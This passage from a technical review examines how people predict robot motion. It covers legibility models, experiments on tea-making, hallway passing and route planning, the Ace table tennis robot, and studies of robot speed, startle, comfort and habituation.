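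The answer changes if the observer also considers "something else", a hypothesis under which any movement is a thousandth as probable as a straight reach is under B. The observer still gives B a probability of 0.95 after the swing to (1, 1), but only about 0.002 after the swing to (3, 1). A person who saw the second swing would probably conclude that the robot had another target or was broken.

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, deal with this by setting a ceiling $\beta$ on the cost of the path:

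$$\max_\xi \text{Legibility}(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C[\xi] \le \beta$$

The "trust region" here is the set of permitted paths, where the observer model can be trusted. The term does not refer to a person's trust in the robot.

An experiment tested seven ceilings on a path's inefficiency, using videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals, and collected 297 usable responses. The lowest ceiling allowed only the straight path, and the others doubled from 10 to 320. Every path with a ceiling of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight one, and the average legibility score peaked at a ceiling of 40. The ceiling explained about 20% of the variation in scores.

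Legibility did not fall significantly at the highest ceilings, although the researchers had expected it to fall again there. With the most exaggerated paths, people either answered at the very start or waited for the end, so their scores gave little information about the middle of the path. In a follow-up, 90 people therefore watched exactly the first half of a path before guessing the goal. They were more accurate and more confident with a ceiling of 40 than with the straight path or a ceiling of 320. At 320 they also believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. The figure of 40 depends on the layout and on how the researchers measured cost, so it can't be copied to another robot.

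### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that the planner correctly represents the cost function the observer expects the robot to minimise. The five people's descriptions of HERB's reach suggest that this is the hardest assumption to meet. *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that earlier planners used observer models hand-written by engineers, and proposes learning them from people instead.

Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, checked how well ten such scores, including Dragan's, agree with people's guesses. Each of 640 people watched one of eight reaches by a real robot arm, in clips showing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the movement. Most scores had a correlation of around 0.5 in size with the share of correct guesses. All the scores designed as rewards correlated negatively. Those scores also penalise long paths, and people guessed better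 from the longer clips, which showed more of the movement.

In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated reaches from one of three angles. This time Dragan's score correlated negatively with their guesses, because it ranked the straighter reach as more legible. With only two reaches, this was a single wrong ranking, and Wallkotter and colleagues had not tuned any of the scores to their scenes. Their results are a reason to test a score on the robot and in the room where it will be used, but they don't show that the underlying idea is wrong.

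The model also needs a short list of possible goals. If three glasses stand in a row, the robot cannot exaggerate its reach for the middle one, because leaning either way would suggest that it was reaching for an outer glass. In a hallway, the useful list may be the sides on which the robot could pass, since a pedestrian has little need to know its destination. Dragan and Srinivasa show a case in which the legible path runs closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that path better distinguishes the two possible goals. If the obstacle were a person's arm, the robot could come uncomfortably close in making its goal clear.

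Another assumption is that the observer sees the robot's exact position throughout. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, call such an observer omniscient. But a swing to the right that is easy to see from above is almost invisible from the side. Their method projects the path onto the observer's field of view and calculates the cost there. Seen from the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher up, so the robot indicates it by raising its hand.

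One study tested paths adapted to the viewer's angle on a simulated seven-joint arm, collecting 278 usable responses from people who saw it from one of two angles. When the path was planned for an omniscient observer, 20% of guesses about the goal were right. Adapting it to the viewer's angle raised this to only 44%. In an earlier test with a dot, several people thought the dot was changing goals when its raised path curved back down. When several people are watching a robot, a movement that is clear from one side of the table may mislead someone on the other.

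### The distracted observer

A person can have a good view of the robot and pay it little attention. Goyal and colleagues represent this with a parameter $\lambda$ that divides the cost:

$$P(G \mid \xi) = \frac{\exp(-C(\xi, G)/\lambda)}{\sum_{G'} \exp(-C(\xi, G')/\lambda)}$$

Here $C(\xi, G)$ is the cost of reaching $G$ given the movement so far, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate goals. As $\lambda$ grows, the differences in cost count for less and the belief flattens until every goal looks equally likely. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the observer becomes certain of the cheapest explanation. Applied to the wasted costs of the two routes to glass B, the parameter gives these beliefs:

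| $\lambda$ | Straight path, seen at (0.25, 1) | Detour, seen at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (very attentive) | 0.83 | 0.998 |
| 1 (as before) | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 10 (very distracted) | 0.52 | 0.58 |

A distracted observer with $\lambda = 3$ learns slightly more from the detour than an observer with $\lambda = 1$ learns from the straight path. Exaggeration can therefore make up for some inattention, at least in the model.

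The parameter $\lambda$ describes distraction crudely, because it treats a person as equally unsure throughout the movement. Someone looking at a phone may instead miss the first half of a reach and then watch the rest closely, much as if their view had been blocked at first. $\lambda$ is also hard to measure, because tripling it has the same effect on the belief as cutting the cost per unit of length to a third. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a person's guesses alone whether the person was distracted or did not expect the robot to be very efficient.

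### When the robot optimises something else

In the worked example, the hand's path is optimal by the same standard the observer uses to judge it, but a reward-trained robot may optimise for something an onlooker doesn't expect. Suppose the hand is going for glass A, and its fastest route first swings right through (1, 1) because that spares a slow joint. When the hand reaches (1, 1), an onlooker who expects short paths will be 95% sure that it is going for B. An onlooker who watches more closely, with $\lambda = 0.5$, will be 99.8% sure of the wrong glass.

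To avoid the mistake, the onlooker would have to infer the goal $G$ and the reward $R$ together:

$$P(G, R \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto P(\xi_{S\to Q} \mid G, R)\,P(G)\,P(R)$$

The first few centimetres of a reach rarely contain enough information for an observer to infer both the robot's goal and what it optimises. The user who asked for glass A knows the goal, $G$, so the arm's swing may surprise him but won't mislead him about the target. A visitor who did not hear the request knows neither the goal nor what the robot optimises. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes short, efficient paths as predictable to a person who already knows the goal. To predict the path of a reward-trained robot, that person must also know what the robot optimises, unless its reward happens to favour the path people would expect anyway.

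Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, argue that people can predict what a robot will do in new situations only if they understand its objective. They need a sense of its trade-offs, such as how much safety it gives up for speed, even if they couldn't write the objective down. Everyday behaviour often hides these trade-offs. A self-driving car alone on a motorway drives the same way whether it is cautious or aggressive, and the difference shows only when it has to choose between merging in front of another car and merging behind it. Similarly, watching a robot arm fetch glasses from an empty counter gives people little idea of how close it would pass to someone's hand.

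Huang and colleagues had a simulated car choose examples of its own driving to teach people its priorities. The car chose them using different models of how people learn. Examples chosen with one model that allowed for imperfect reasoning helped people anticipate the car better than examples chosen with a model that assumed perfect reasoning. The other models that allowed for imperfect reasoning did about as well as the one that assumed perfect reasoning.

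People can also learn to predict a robot's motion by watching it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, found that watching made the motion significantly more predictable, but that the benefit depended on how natural the motion was. If that holds for reward-trained robots, the routes that differ most from human ones will be the hardest to learn. A visitor may see the robot reach only once, and so have less chance to learn them than a user who may have weeks.

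## Do people nearby mispredict optimised motion?

Most people in the legibility experiments watched a video and guessed what the robot would do, whereas someone who shares a room with a robot has to act on the guess, often while busy with something else. In the experiments that come closest to this, efficient robots caused problems mainly when two ways of continuing a movement looked about equally good, such as a reach towards two cups that stand close together or an approach that could pass on either side. People then waited or committed to the wrong one. Of the physical robots in these experiments, only a table tennis player learned its movements from a reward, and the others followed planners that engineers had written.

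### Making tea with a robot

In 2015, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. Everyone did the task with three motion planners. The functional planner grew a tree of random arm positions until a branch reached the cup without a collision, then shortened the path somewhat. The predictable planner minimised

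$$C[\xi] = \frac{1}{2}\int \xi'(t)^2\,dt$$

which is half the squared speed added up over the movement, and which favours a direct path at a steady pace. The legible planner exaggerated the reach to one side, using the legibility formula. All the movements lasted equally long, so no planner gained from moving faster.

The test was the third of four orders, when the cups stood close together and far from the robot. The researchers timed how long people took, from the robot's first movement, to name the right colour or reach for the right ingredients. People needed a third less time with the legible planner than with the predictable one, and 17 of the 18 were quicker with it. They were slowest by far with the functional planner. On the first order, when the cups stood well apart, the predictable and legible planners did equally well.

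The functional planner's twisting reaches are a poor stand-in for reward-trained motion because they were less efficient than the predictable planner's. The researchers also generated several paths for each reach and kept the least legible, so the result shows how badly a random planner can do, which may be much worse than it usually does. The predictable planner has more in common with a reward-trained policy because it optimises an objective, although the researchers chose one that earlier work had found to match people's expectations. A policy that saves time or reduces strain on a motor would probably be harder to anticipate than the predictable planner's motion, but the study does not show how much harder.

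Guessing the cup earlier did not reliably help people finish the order sooner. Fifteen people were faster with the legible planner than with the predictable one, measured from the robot's first movement to the last ingredient on the tray, but the average difference was not statistically significant. In video recordings, some people guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to check.

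People's memories of the motion were also unreliable. Some described the predictable planner's direct reach as inefficient, or wrongly thought that the arm had first gone towards the other cup. Their ratings of how predictable and how legible each planner was had a correlation of 0.91. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalising, by judging that they would have expected whichever motion made the task easier. When they tested this online with 16 people who did not have to infer a goal, about 70% of the choices favoured the predictable planner as the better match to expectations. A questionnaire that asks co-workers whether a robot moves predictably may therefore measure how easy the robot is to work with.

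The functional planner unsettled some people even on orders where they already knew which cup the robot would take. One woman was less confident of the answer on those orders. Others thought the arm was searching or had tricked them.

### Guessing what comes next

A person who knows that a robot is clearing the table may still not know which cup it will take next. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, measured how well the start of a plan gives away the rest. If a plan consists of actions $a_1$ to $a_T$, the start is $S$ and the overall goal is $G$, its $t$-predictability is

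$$\mathcal{P}_t = P(a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_T \mid S, G, a_1, \ldots, a_t)$$

This is the probability that someone who knows the goal and has seen the first $t$ actions correctly guesses all the others. With $t = 0$, it is ordinary predictability. In the observer model, a plan's probability again falls exponentially as its cost rises.

Suppose a robot has to collect three cups. Cup A is a metre straight ahead, and cups B and C are a metre further on, one a metre to the left and the other a metre to the right. With a penalty of 5 per metre of travel, the model gives these figures:

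| | Shortest order (A, B, C) | Clearer order (B, A, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | 4.41 m | 5.06 m |
| Probability of guessing the whole order before the robot moves | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Probability of guessing the rest after the first cup | 0.50 | 0.95 |

After the robot takes cup A, cups B and C are equally good next steps, so the observer can only guess which it will take. If the robot starts with B instead, the observer will be surprised but can then predict the rest.

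Fisac and colleagues tested three planners online with 200 people. Participants practised finding the quickest route through a set of targets. They then saw a robot visit zero, one or two of five or six targets and clicked on the rest in the order they expected the robot to visit them. One planner took the shortest route, which is the best choice for an observer who has seen nothing. The second optimised for an observer who had seen the robot visit one target, and the third for an observer who had seen it visit two.

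The shortest route was the easiest to guess for people who had seen no moves, and they preferred the robot that took it. People who had seen one or two moves predicted that route less accurately than the route of a robot that had planned for observers who had seen that many. Seeing a second move did not significantly improve their guesses about the shortest route. One of them compared the efficient robot to "a dysfunctional computer", and another wondered whether the robot was efficient and they were too dumb to see it. The observer model's probabilities correlated at 0.87 with how often people guessed correctly.

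These people had just practised finding short routes, so the robot's criterion was familiar to them. They still mispredicted its route, partly because several routes were nearly as short as the shortest. A reward-trained policy may choose between such routes based on differences too small for anyone to notice, though the experiment did not include one. The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary room, because the researchers selected layouts in which the three planners took different routes and planning for the observer was expected to bring the largest gains.

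The robot that planned for the observer by optimising for two observed moves often started so strangely that it confused or frustrated people, even those whose predictions it helped.

In a second experiment, 14 people used a smartphone to steer a toy robot around a floor with five targets. A larger robot visited the targets in its own order, and the person had to reach its third, fourth and fifth targets before it did and disable a sensor at each. A person who mispredicted the order could drive to the wrong target and lose the round. People succeeded more often when the larger robot planned its route to be predictable to an observer who had seen one move than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred the more predictable robot.

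The same idea applies to a single movement. Fisac and colleagues derive that a robot should go through a narrow gap rather than a wide one to help people predict the rest of its path, because the narrow gap leaves fewer good ways to continue. They did not test this on people.

### Passing in a hallway

In a hallway, people mostly have to predict which side the robot will pass on. Goyal and colleagues built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long at the University of Michigan and had 45 people walk up and down it, placing stickers on an easel at each end. A wheeled robot came towards them on every trip. It used five controllers in turn. All five planned about three seconds ahead but signalled different things.

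One controller signalled the robot's destination by driving straight towards the far end of the hallway. Another signalled a side that the researchers had assigned at random. Two adapted to the person. One of these chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take, and the other reinforced whichever side the person and the robot were already drifting towards. The fifth controller only avoided collisions.

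| What the robot signalled | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Passing distance settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side already emerging | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 0.23 |
| Side the person seemed less likely to take | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 0.19 |
| Random side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 0.18 |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 0.09 |

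To calculate the times in the table, the researchers worked out at every moment how close the pair would come if both kept their current velocity. They counted the passing distance as settled once this predicted distance rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there.

The controller that signalled the robot's destination had the lowest average competence rating, but it was significantly lower than only the two adaptive controllers. Compared with those two, people also found it more mentally and physically demanding and more frustrating, and they sped up and slowed down more abruptly. Ratings of how well people felt they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly. The straight path conveyed the destination well enough, but a pedestrian needs to know what the robot will do in the next two seconds.

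It is less clear how much of this was misprediction. People complained that the destination-signalling robot ignored their location and took the path they were on, but a person can foresee that a robot will keep to its path and still resent having to step aside. The settling time has a similar weakness, because a robot that swerves early widens the predicted gap even if the person has not understood its motion.

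The random-side controller helps to separate the two explanations because it signalled a side without accommodating the person. People moved more smoothly with it than with the controller that signalled nothing, and the passing distance settled almost a second earlier, though they rated it no more competent. Local custom does not explain the gain, since the random-side robot broke the passing convention in 51% of encounters, whereas 81% of encounters with the destination-signalling robot and 76% with the non-signalling one ended on the customary side. Committing early to a side therefore seems to help in itself, and adapting that side to the person makes people like the robot better.

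A second group of 45 people met three of the controllers while walking the hallway, listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They rated the three similarly but moved differently around them. The passing distance settled 2.35 seconds before closest approach when the robot reinforced the side on which they were starting to pass, compared with 0.81 seconds when it signalled nothing. People also changed speed less abruptly around the reinforcing robot. Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted pedestrians may respond to motion at the edge of their attention without consciously interpreting it. The robot's own swerving could again explain part of the difference.

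### A table tennis robot that professionals could not read

Sony AI trained a table tennis robot called Ace by reinforcement learning in simulation. Sony AI (2026) reports that Ace won three of five matches against elite players in the evaluation published in *Nature*, which took place in April 2025. Ace could not yet beat professionals at that time. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace played eight professionals between February and April 2026 and beat seven of them at least once. In the matches with outside umpires, Ace won every time against Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world ranking, and Miu Hirano, who once ranked fifth. It won half its matches against one male professional and a third of its matches against another.

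Several opponents said they struggled against Ace because they could not read it. Mayuka Taira, who lost to Ace in December 2025, called it "very hard to predict" and said it shows no emotion, in comments that Sony AI supplied and Dunham reported for Reuters. She said that without visible reactions, she could not tell which shots it disliked. Hirano similarly said that she might attack harder against a person who is losing, to break their spirit, but that Ace simply reset after a mistake.

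This is weaker evidence than it first appears that people struggle to predict reward-trained motion, because being hard to read is an advantage in table tennis and Sony AI deliberately worked towards it. The policy can aim left, middle or right with any of three kinds of spin, and during matches the system samples from these nine skills partly to make Ace less predictable. Ace's serves also come from a search that favours novelty. There is no such reason to vary how a kitchen robot fetches a glass.

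By Hirano's account, it was hard to predict where Ace would hit the ball because it moved like a very good human player, which also counts against treating it as alien. She said that few strong players hit while moving, and that "the stronger the player, the less busy they look". Like them, Ace moves early, stops and then hits, which leaves the opponent little body movement to read.

For the 2026 matches, Sony AI added a training reward for being in a position that allows dexterous movement at the moment of the hit. The reward is larger if the robot's base moves little between the bounce and the hit, which encourages Ace to get into place beforehand. This matches the habit Hirano described, although Sony AI does not connect the two. If they are connected, a reward meant only to improve Ace's shots also removed the preparatory movements that opponents use to predict a shot. A household robot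 could lose useful cues in the same way, without anyone intending to hide them.

Opponents also had little time. According to the consumer technology site Techlicious, Ace hits the ball sooner after the bounce than people do and reacts in about 10 milliseconds, compared with 230 for a person. Nobody measured how often the professionals predicted Ace's shots correctly, or compared those predictions with the ones they make against people. The professionals' accounts came through Sony AI and concern the ball's direction more than the robot's path. They show that a reward-trained robot can be hard for experts to predict, but not how much of the difficulty came from optimised motion.

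### When the person and the agent are on the same side

In cooperative games, unlike in table tennis, an artificial player gains nothing by confusing its human partner. Researchers often train such players by self-play, where they practise with copies of themselves, and the copies can settle on conventions that no person shares. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this in a game based on *Overcooked*, where players cook and deliver dishes together. Self-play agents scored well with each other. With people, they scored worse than agents that had trained with a model of human play, although the gap was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues had people play *Hanabi*, a card game in which players give each other limited hints about their cards. Teams scored about as well with a learned agent as with one that followed hand-written rules,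 but people clearly preferred the rule-following agent.

Later methods train agents with a varied set of partners so that the agents rely less on private conventions. All these games are played on a screen, where a mistimed move loses points and players don't have to judge the path of a heavy robot arm. The games support the idea that optimisation can produce behaviour that partners find hard to follow, even when agent and partner share a goal.

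In *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024), 22 people watched short online clips of two simulated agents on a motorway or an obstacle course, then guessed the robot's next three actions. The researchers generated movement for both settings with reward-maximising agents, which learned by reinforcement learning on the obstacle course. A model that sorted behaviour into a few broad patterns, such as merging left or heading for a particular goal, matched people's guesses better than a model with finer gradations.

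Parekh and colleagues compared the guesses with the two models but did not report how often people were right, so the study does not show whether reward-trained motion misled them. It does suggest which errors to look for. A man beside a robot arm may correctly recognise that it is reaching for a glass but have no expectation of how close its elbow will pass. If people predict in broad categories, a robot can make the kind of movement they expect and still surprise them by a few centimetres, which is enough to hit a wrist.

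### Does a more humanlike arm help?

People anticipated handovers sooner when a robot's speed rose and fell like a human hand's. This and other results suggest that humanlike motion should be easier to predict, but the experiments measured how soon people reacted, and motion can look human without revealing the robot's goal.

Kebüde, Eteke and Sezgin tested goal prediction more directly in 2018. They first looked for cues in human reaching that change when a person intends to communicate a goal. They then built combinations of cues into a simulated robot's reach-to-grasp movements and asked 30 people to guess the target while the arm was still moving. People guessed faster and more accurately with two of the individual cues and several of the combinations. Another cue had no effect, and exaggeration made the movement less expressive, to the researchers' surprise.

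The result for exaggeration conflicts with the tea experiment, in which a reach exaggerated to one side helped almost everyone. The conflict could be due to the different robots, the different ways of constructing the exaggeration, or the weaker sense of depth from a simulated arm on a screen than from a real one across a table. Both studies fit the view that certain features of human movement give information about the goal, but that overall resemblance to a person does not guarantee this. The example of Ace also shows that some human habits, such as standing still before a shot, conceal what comes next.

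### Does familiarity cure it?

People can learn a robot's motion by watching it, but in Dragan and Srinivasa's earlier experiment they learned natural motion more easily than unnatural motion. The newer tea experiment gives a hint about what people learn. One man noticed that the robot took the cups in the same order each time. By his third round he hardly needed to watch the arm, and he named the right cup almost at once, even with the functional planner. He had learned the task, so the odd motion no longer mattered to him, but he would have lost this advantage if the robot had changed the order.

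Fisac and colleagues' participants had more chance to learn. They saw each robot on 15 layouts, and after every guess an animation showed them what it did next. Across those trials, people who had seen at least one move were still less accurate with the shortest-route robot than with a robot that had planned for them. The published analysis of accuracy does not separate early trials from late ones, so participants may have learned something.

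Ace played one professional, Shiomi, who once ranked 32nd in the world, in two sessions. It won 75% of their matches in February 2026 and every match three weeks later. Having played Ace before evidently did not make it easy to beat, though Ace may have improved between the sessions, and neither session had an outside umpire. Hirano thought top players would want to practise with the robot, which implies she expected people to learn something from it.

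Even a user who has learned a robot's habits may have to start again when the manufacturer retrains the policy.

### The missing variable is speed

The hallway robot never exceeded 0.33 metres a second, the manufacturer's recommended limit, while the undistracted walkers averaged 1.11. The people therefore covered most of the distance between them and the robot, and could slow down whenever they were unsure. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their results are for a single operating speed.

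With the best controller, the passing distance settled 1.63 seconds before closest approach. At their combined speed of 1.44 metres a second, the robot and the person were then about 2.3 metres apart. By a rough calculation, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would have to settle the passing distance at about 4.3 metres apart to give the person the same time. If the two had started at opposite ends of the 5.8-metre hallway, the person would have had about 0.6 seconds to notice the signal and respond by then.

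The tea experiment cannot fill the gap because it gave every movement the same duration. Ace moves fast, but its opponents are professionals at anticipating fast movement and stand at the far end of a table almost three metres long. Someone chopping onions next to a robot arm has neither their skill nor their distance from the robot.

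## What does speed itself do to the people beside a robot?

If the arm at the kitchen counter starts half a metre from the man's wrist and moves towards it at 0.5 metres a second, it reaches him after one second. At 2 metres a second it takes a quarter of a second, barely longer than a person's reaction time of about 0.23 seconds. The figures in the table are for an arm that moves at a constant speed and strikes like a 4-kilogram mass.

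| Speed | Time to cover 0.5 m | Time left after a 0.23 s reaction | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 2.0 s | 1.77 s | 0.125 J |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.0 s | 0.77 s | 0.5 J |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.27 s | 2 J |
| 2 m/s | 0.25 s | 0.02 s | 8 J |

Kinetic energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so each doubling of speed quadruples the energy while halving the time.

The man also needs time to move his hand. If pulling it clear takes another 0.3 seconds, he must recognise the danger while the arm is still at least $0.53v$ away, which is 27 centimetres at 0.5 metres a second and 1.06 metres at 2 metres a second. The fast arm started closer than that, so he could not get clear even if he could tell exactly where it was going from its first centimetre of movement. He would have to know something beforehand, for example that the arm fetches a glass after every order, so that he could keep his hands off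 its route. A reaction time of 0.23 seconds is also optimistic for someone who is looking at an onion, or who has to choose between pulling back and pressing stop.

### When the person flinches

A fast approach can also cause an injury without touching anyone, because a man who flinches with a kitchen knife in his hand may cut himself. Nertinger, Kirschner and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of robot motion and human factors on users' perceived safety*, describe a control scheme that addresses this, the expectable motion unit. It slows the robot according to its distance from a person, to limit how often people startle. The scheme rests on an experiment with 29 people, which related the robot's speed and distance to how often they made sudden involuntary movements. In outline, the engineers choose an acceptable probability $p^*$, and at distance $d$ the robot may go no faster than

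$$v_{\max}(d) = \max\{\,v : P(\text{involuntary movement} \mid v, d) \le p^*\,\}$$

Even with a small $p^*$, startles can add up over many approaches. At 5% per approach, a person has a 64% chance of flinching at least once in 20 approaches, if the approaches are independent. They probably aren't, since startle tends to weaken with repetition. Nertinger and colleagues expect the scheme's guarantee to depend on the person, because people differ in how safe they feel. A speed limit fitted to the average of 29 people may be too high for someone who startles easily.

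### Stress and comfort at different speeds

*Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers* (Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier experiments by Askin and Bitsch and by groups led by Lu, Slajpah, Koppenborg and Neggers.

| Experiment | Speeds | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Askin and Bitsch: robot places screws during assembly | 0.18, 0.34 and 0.51 m/s | They preferred the middle speed |
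| Lu: robot approaches from the front or side | 0.5 and 1 m/s | More stress and mental demand at 1 m/s, particularly from the side |
| Slajpah: robot approaches a sitting or standing person | Faster speed 0.8 m/s | Higher arousal and less safety at the faster speed, especially when standing |
| Koppenborg: shared industrial task | 0.75 and 1.4 m/s | More workload, anxiety and sense of risk at 1.4 m/s |
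| Neggers: robot passes 0.6 to 1.2 m away | 0.35, 0.8, 1.25 and 1.7 m/s | The slowest speed was best at 0.6 m, and 0.8 m/s at every other distance |

High speeds are stressful in most of these experiments, but what counts as high varies. People found 0.5 metres per second too fast for a robot placing screws, but 0.8 metres per second comfortable for one going past. Neggers and colleagues attributed the discomfort at the slowest speed to the extra waiting.

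Koppenborg's virtual reality experiment also varied how predictable the robot's path was. Participants performed the task worse when the path was less predictable, and rated their workload and anxiety higher when the robot moved faster. A fast robot may therefore be tiring to work beside even when people can predict its path.

People may accept the drawbacks of a fast robot because they feel they are getting more done. In *Relationship between acceptance of collaborative robots and stress* (2024), 25 people did an assembly task with a small two-armed robot that moved at a low and a high speed. At the high speed they believed they could work faster and be more productive, but they also reported a higher workload, which a manager would have missed by asking only whether the robot helped.

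None of these experiments tested a policy trained on a reward. They are relevant to reward-trained robots only to the extent that training makes a robot fast, but the training studies mostly report task time rather than how fast the robot's hand moved near a person.

### Letting people choose the speed

Oechsner and colleagues let 48 people choose how fast a robot arm approached them and how close it stopped. In a laboratory fitted out as a kitchen, the arm, mounted on a ceiling rail, brought them nine objects, from a sponge to a chef's knife, and in some trials approached with an empty gripper. Before each approach, they used sliders to set the speed, between 0.44 and 0.76 metres a second, and the stopping distance. They repeated this until they were comfortable.

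With $p$ as an object's perceived danger on a scale from 0 to 100, their choices fitted two straight lines:

$$\text{speed} = 73.3 - 0.105\,p \ \text{cm/s}, \qquad \text{stopping distance} = 15.2 + 0.144\,p \ \text{cm}$$

For the sponge, this gives a speed of 72.5 centimetres a second and a gap of 16 centimetres. For the knife, it gives 65.9 centimetres a second and 25 centimetres. People therefore wanted the knife to stop further away and approach more slowly, though only by 9%. Slajpah and colleagues suggested that people notice a change in speed only when it reaches about 25 to 30%.

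The chosen speeds were close to the maximum set by local safety law, so some people might have gone higher. But conditions were about as reassuring as possible, because the gripper always came in a straight line at a constant height and moved only after the person pressed start, a control people don't have when a robot decides for itself when to reach. In a pilot study with an empty gripper, people on average judged anything above 0.66 metres a second too fast. Participants in the main study may have accepted higher speeds because they could set the speed themselves, though the two groups also followed different procedures.

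### Slower is not always better

In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) had 111 people work near a robot arm that moved aside to avoid them. The arm slowed down or sped up as it moved aside, and kept a short or long distance from them. People rated it as more hesitant, weaker, more fragile and slightly rougher when it slowed down than when it sped up. On a four-point scale from confident to hesitant, it averaged about 2.5 when slowing down and 2.2 when speeding up. Workload did not differ significantly between any conditions.

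Lopez and colleagues tested ten such scales, and only the results for hesitancy and weakness would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Because the robot sped up to get out of the person's way, the experiment gives no reason to think that people like an arm that accelerates towards them. It also does not report the speeds in metres a second. It does suggest that slowing down near people, the usual cautious choice, can look like uncertainty. An onlooker who reads it as uncertainty may wait for the robot to move while the robot waits for them.

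In *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Cordon, Moss and colleagues, 2025), 19 people carried an 11-kilogram, stretcher-like object together with a robot that had a soft, air-driven arm on a wheeled base. Over 60% said the robot went slower than they wanted. The researchers had capped its speed at 0.5 metres a second, but it rarely came near that. To make the base go faster, people had to move the arm further, which took more effort, and the base sometimes paused while its wheels swivelled. Much of the slowness people reported may have been resistance and delay, which a higher cap would not have fixed.

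### Speed, jerk, direction and surprise

An experiment that doubles a robot's speed usually changes other things too. For a minimum-jerk reach over distance $D$ in time $T$,

$$ \text{peak acceleration} = 5.77\,\frac{D}{T^2}, \qquad \text{peak jerk} = 60\,\frac{D}{T^3}$$

Halving the duration of a reach doubles its peak speed, but it also quadruples the peak acceleration and multiplies the peak jerk by eight. A person who dislikes the faster reach may be reacting to how abruptly it starts.

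In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2025), Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues found that people did not consistently trust a robot's less jerky movements more, though there was reason to expect they would. The robot poured coarse salt, which the 14 participants believed to be hazardous chemicals, into a beaker they were holding. After each pour, participants chose whether they trusted the new movement more than their favourite so far, and an algorithm used the answers to adjust the robot's timing, distance and height. Campagna and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred quick, direct movements. The formulas fit this explanation, because the approach could last from 5 to 10 seconds and the smoothest movements would tend to be the slowest. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from analysing a classifier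 trained on 210 real comparisons and many synthetic ones.

Of these robots, this one was the most like a robot with a learned reward, because people's preferences shaped its motion. People did not simply prefer slow, smooth motion.

It is unclear how much the speed profile matters when the duration stays the same. *But where are you going*, a review of work on mobile robots, concludes that the overall time may matter more to observers than the exact profile. But in the handover experiment by Huber and colleagues, the profile changed how soon people reached for the cube, even though the duration was fixed. Both findings can be right if people respond to timing differences they would not mention when asked.

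Direction has its own effect, as the side approaches in Lu's experiment show. Sudden movement is harder to study because participants know the robot is about to move. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that one unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials, and want evaluations to report such rare events separately. An average comfort rating or average speed would hide these events.

### Do people get used to it?

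Cordon and colleagues' participants rated the robot's safety at 4.26 out of 7 before working with it and 5.47 afterwards. Ratings of human partners also rose in an earlier carrying study, from 6.10 to 6.74, so some of the gain may come from doing the task with any partner. The people working with the robot also controlled its motion with their own hands, unlike someone standing beside an autonomous arm.

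Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, tested a robot that moved by itself or under hidden remote control. In a simulated rescue, 30 people stood by while it passed and 31 waited for it to come and carry them away. It travelled at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.75 metres a second, and everyone saw each speed twice. Bystanders' safety ratings barely changed, from 4.29 out of 5 the first time to 4.30 the second.

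For the people it carried, Pandey and colleagues conclude that repetition made them feel less safe. That conclusion rests on an index,

$$\left(\frac{d - d_{\text{stop}} - D_{\min}}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}\right)^{\rho}$$

where $d$ is the robot's distance, $d_{\text{stop}}$ its stopping distance, $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ fixed limits, and $\rho$ an exponent fitted to each person's ratings. The index fell from 0.88 to 0.83, but the ratings themselves rose from 3.58 to 4.11. If each person's exponent was the same for both trials, the fall in the index reflects how near or how fast the robot came, not how the person felt. The ratings are better evidence on that, and they suggest that people grew more comfortable. Since the results are not broken down by speed, they don't show whether people get used to a fast robot as readily as to a slow one.

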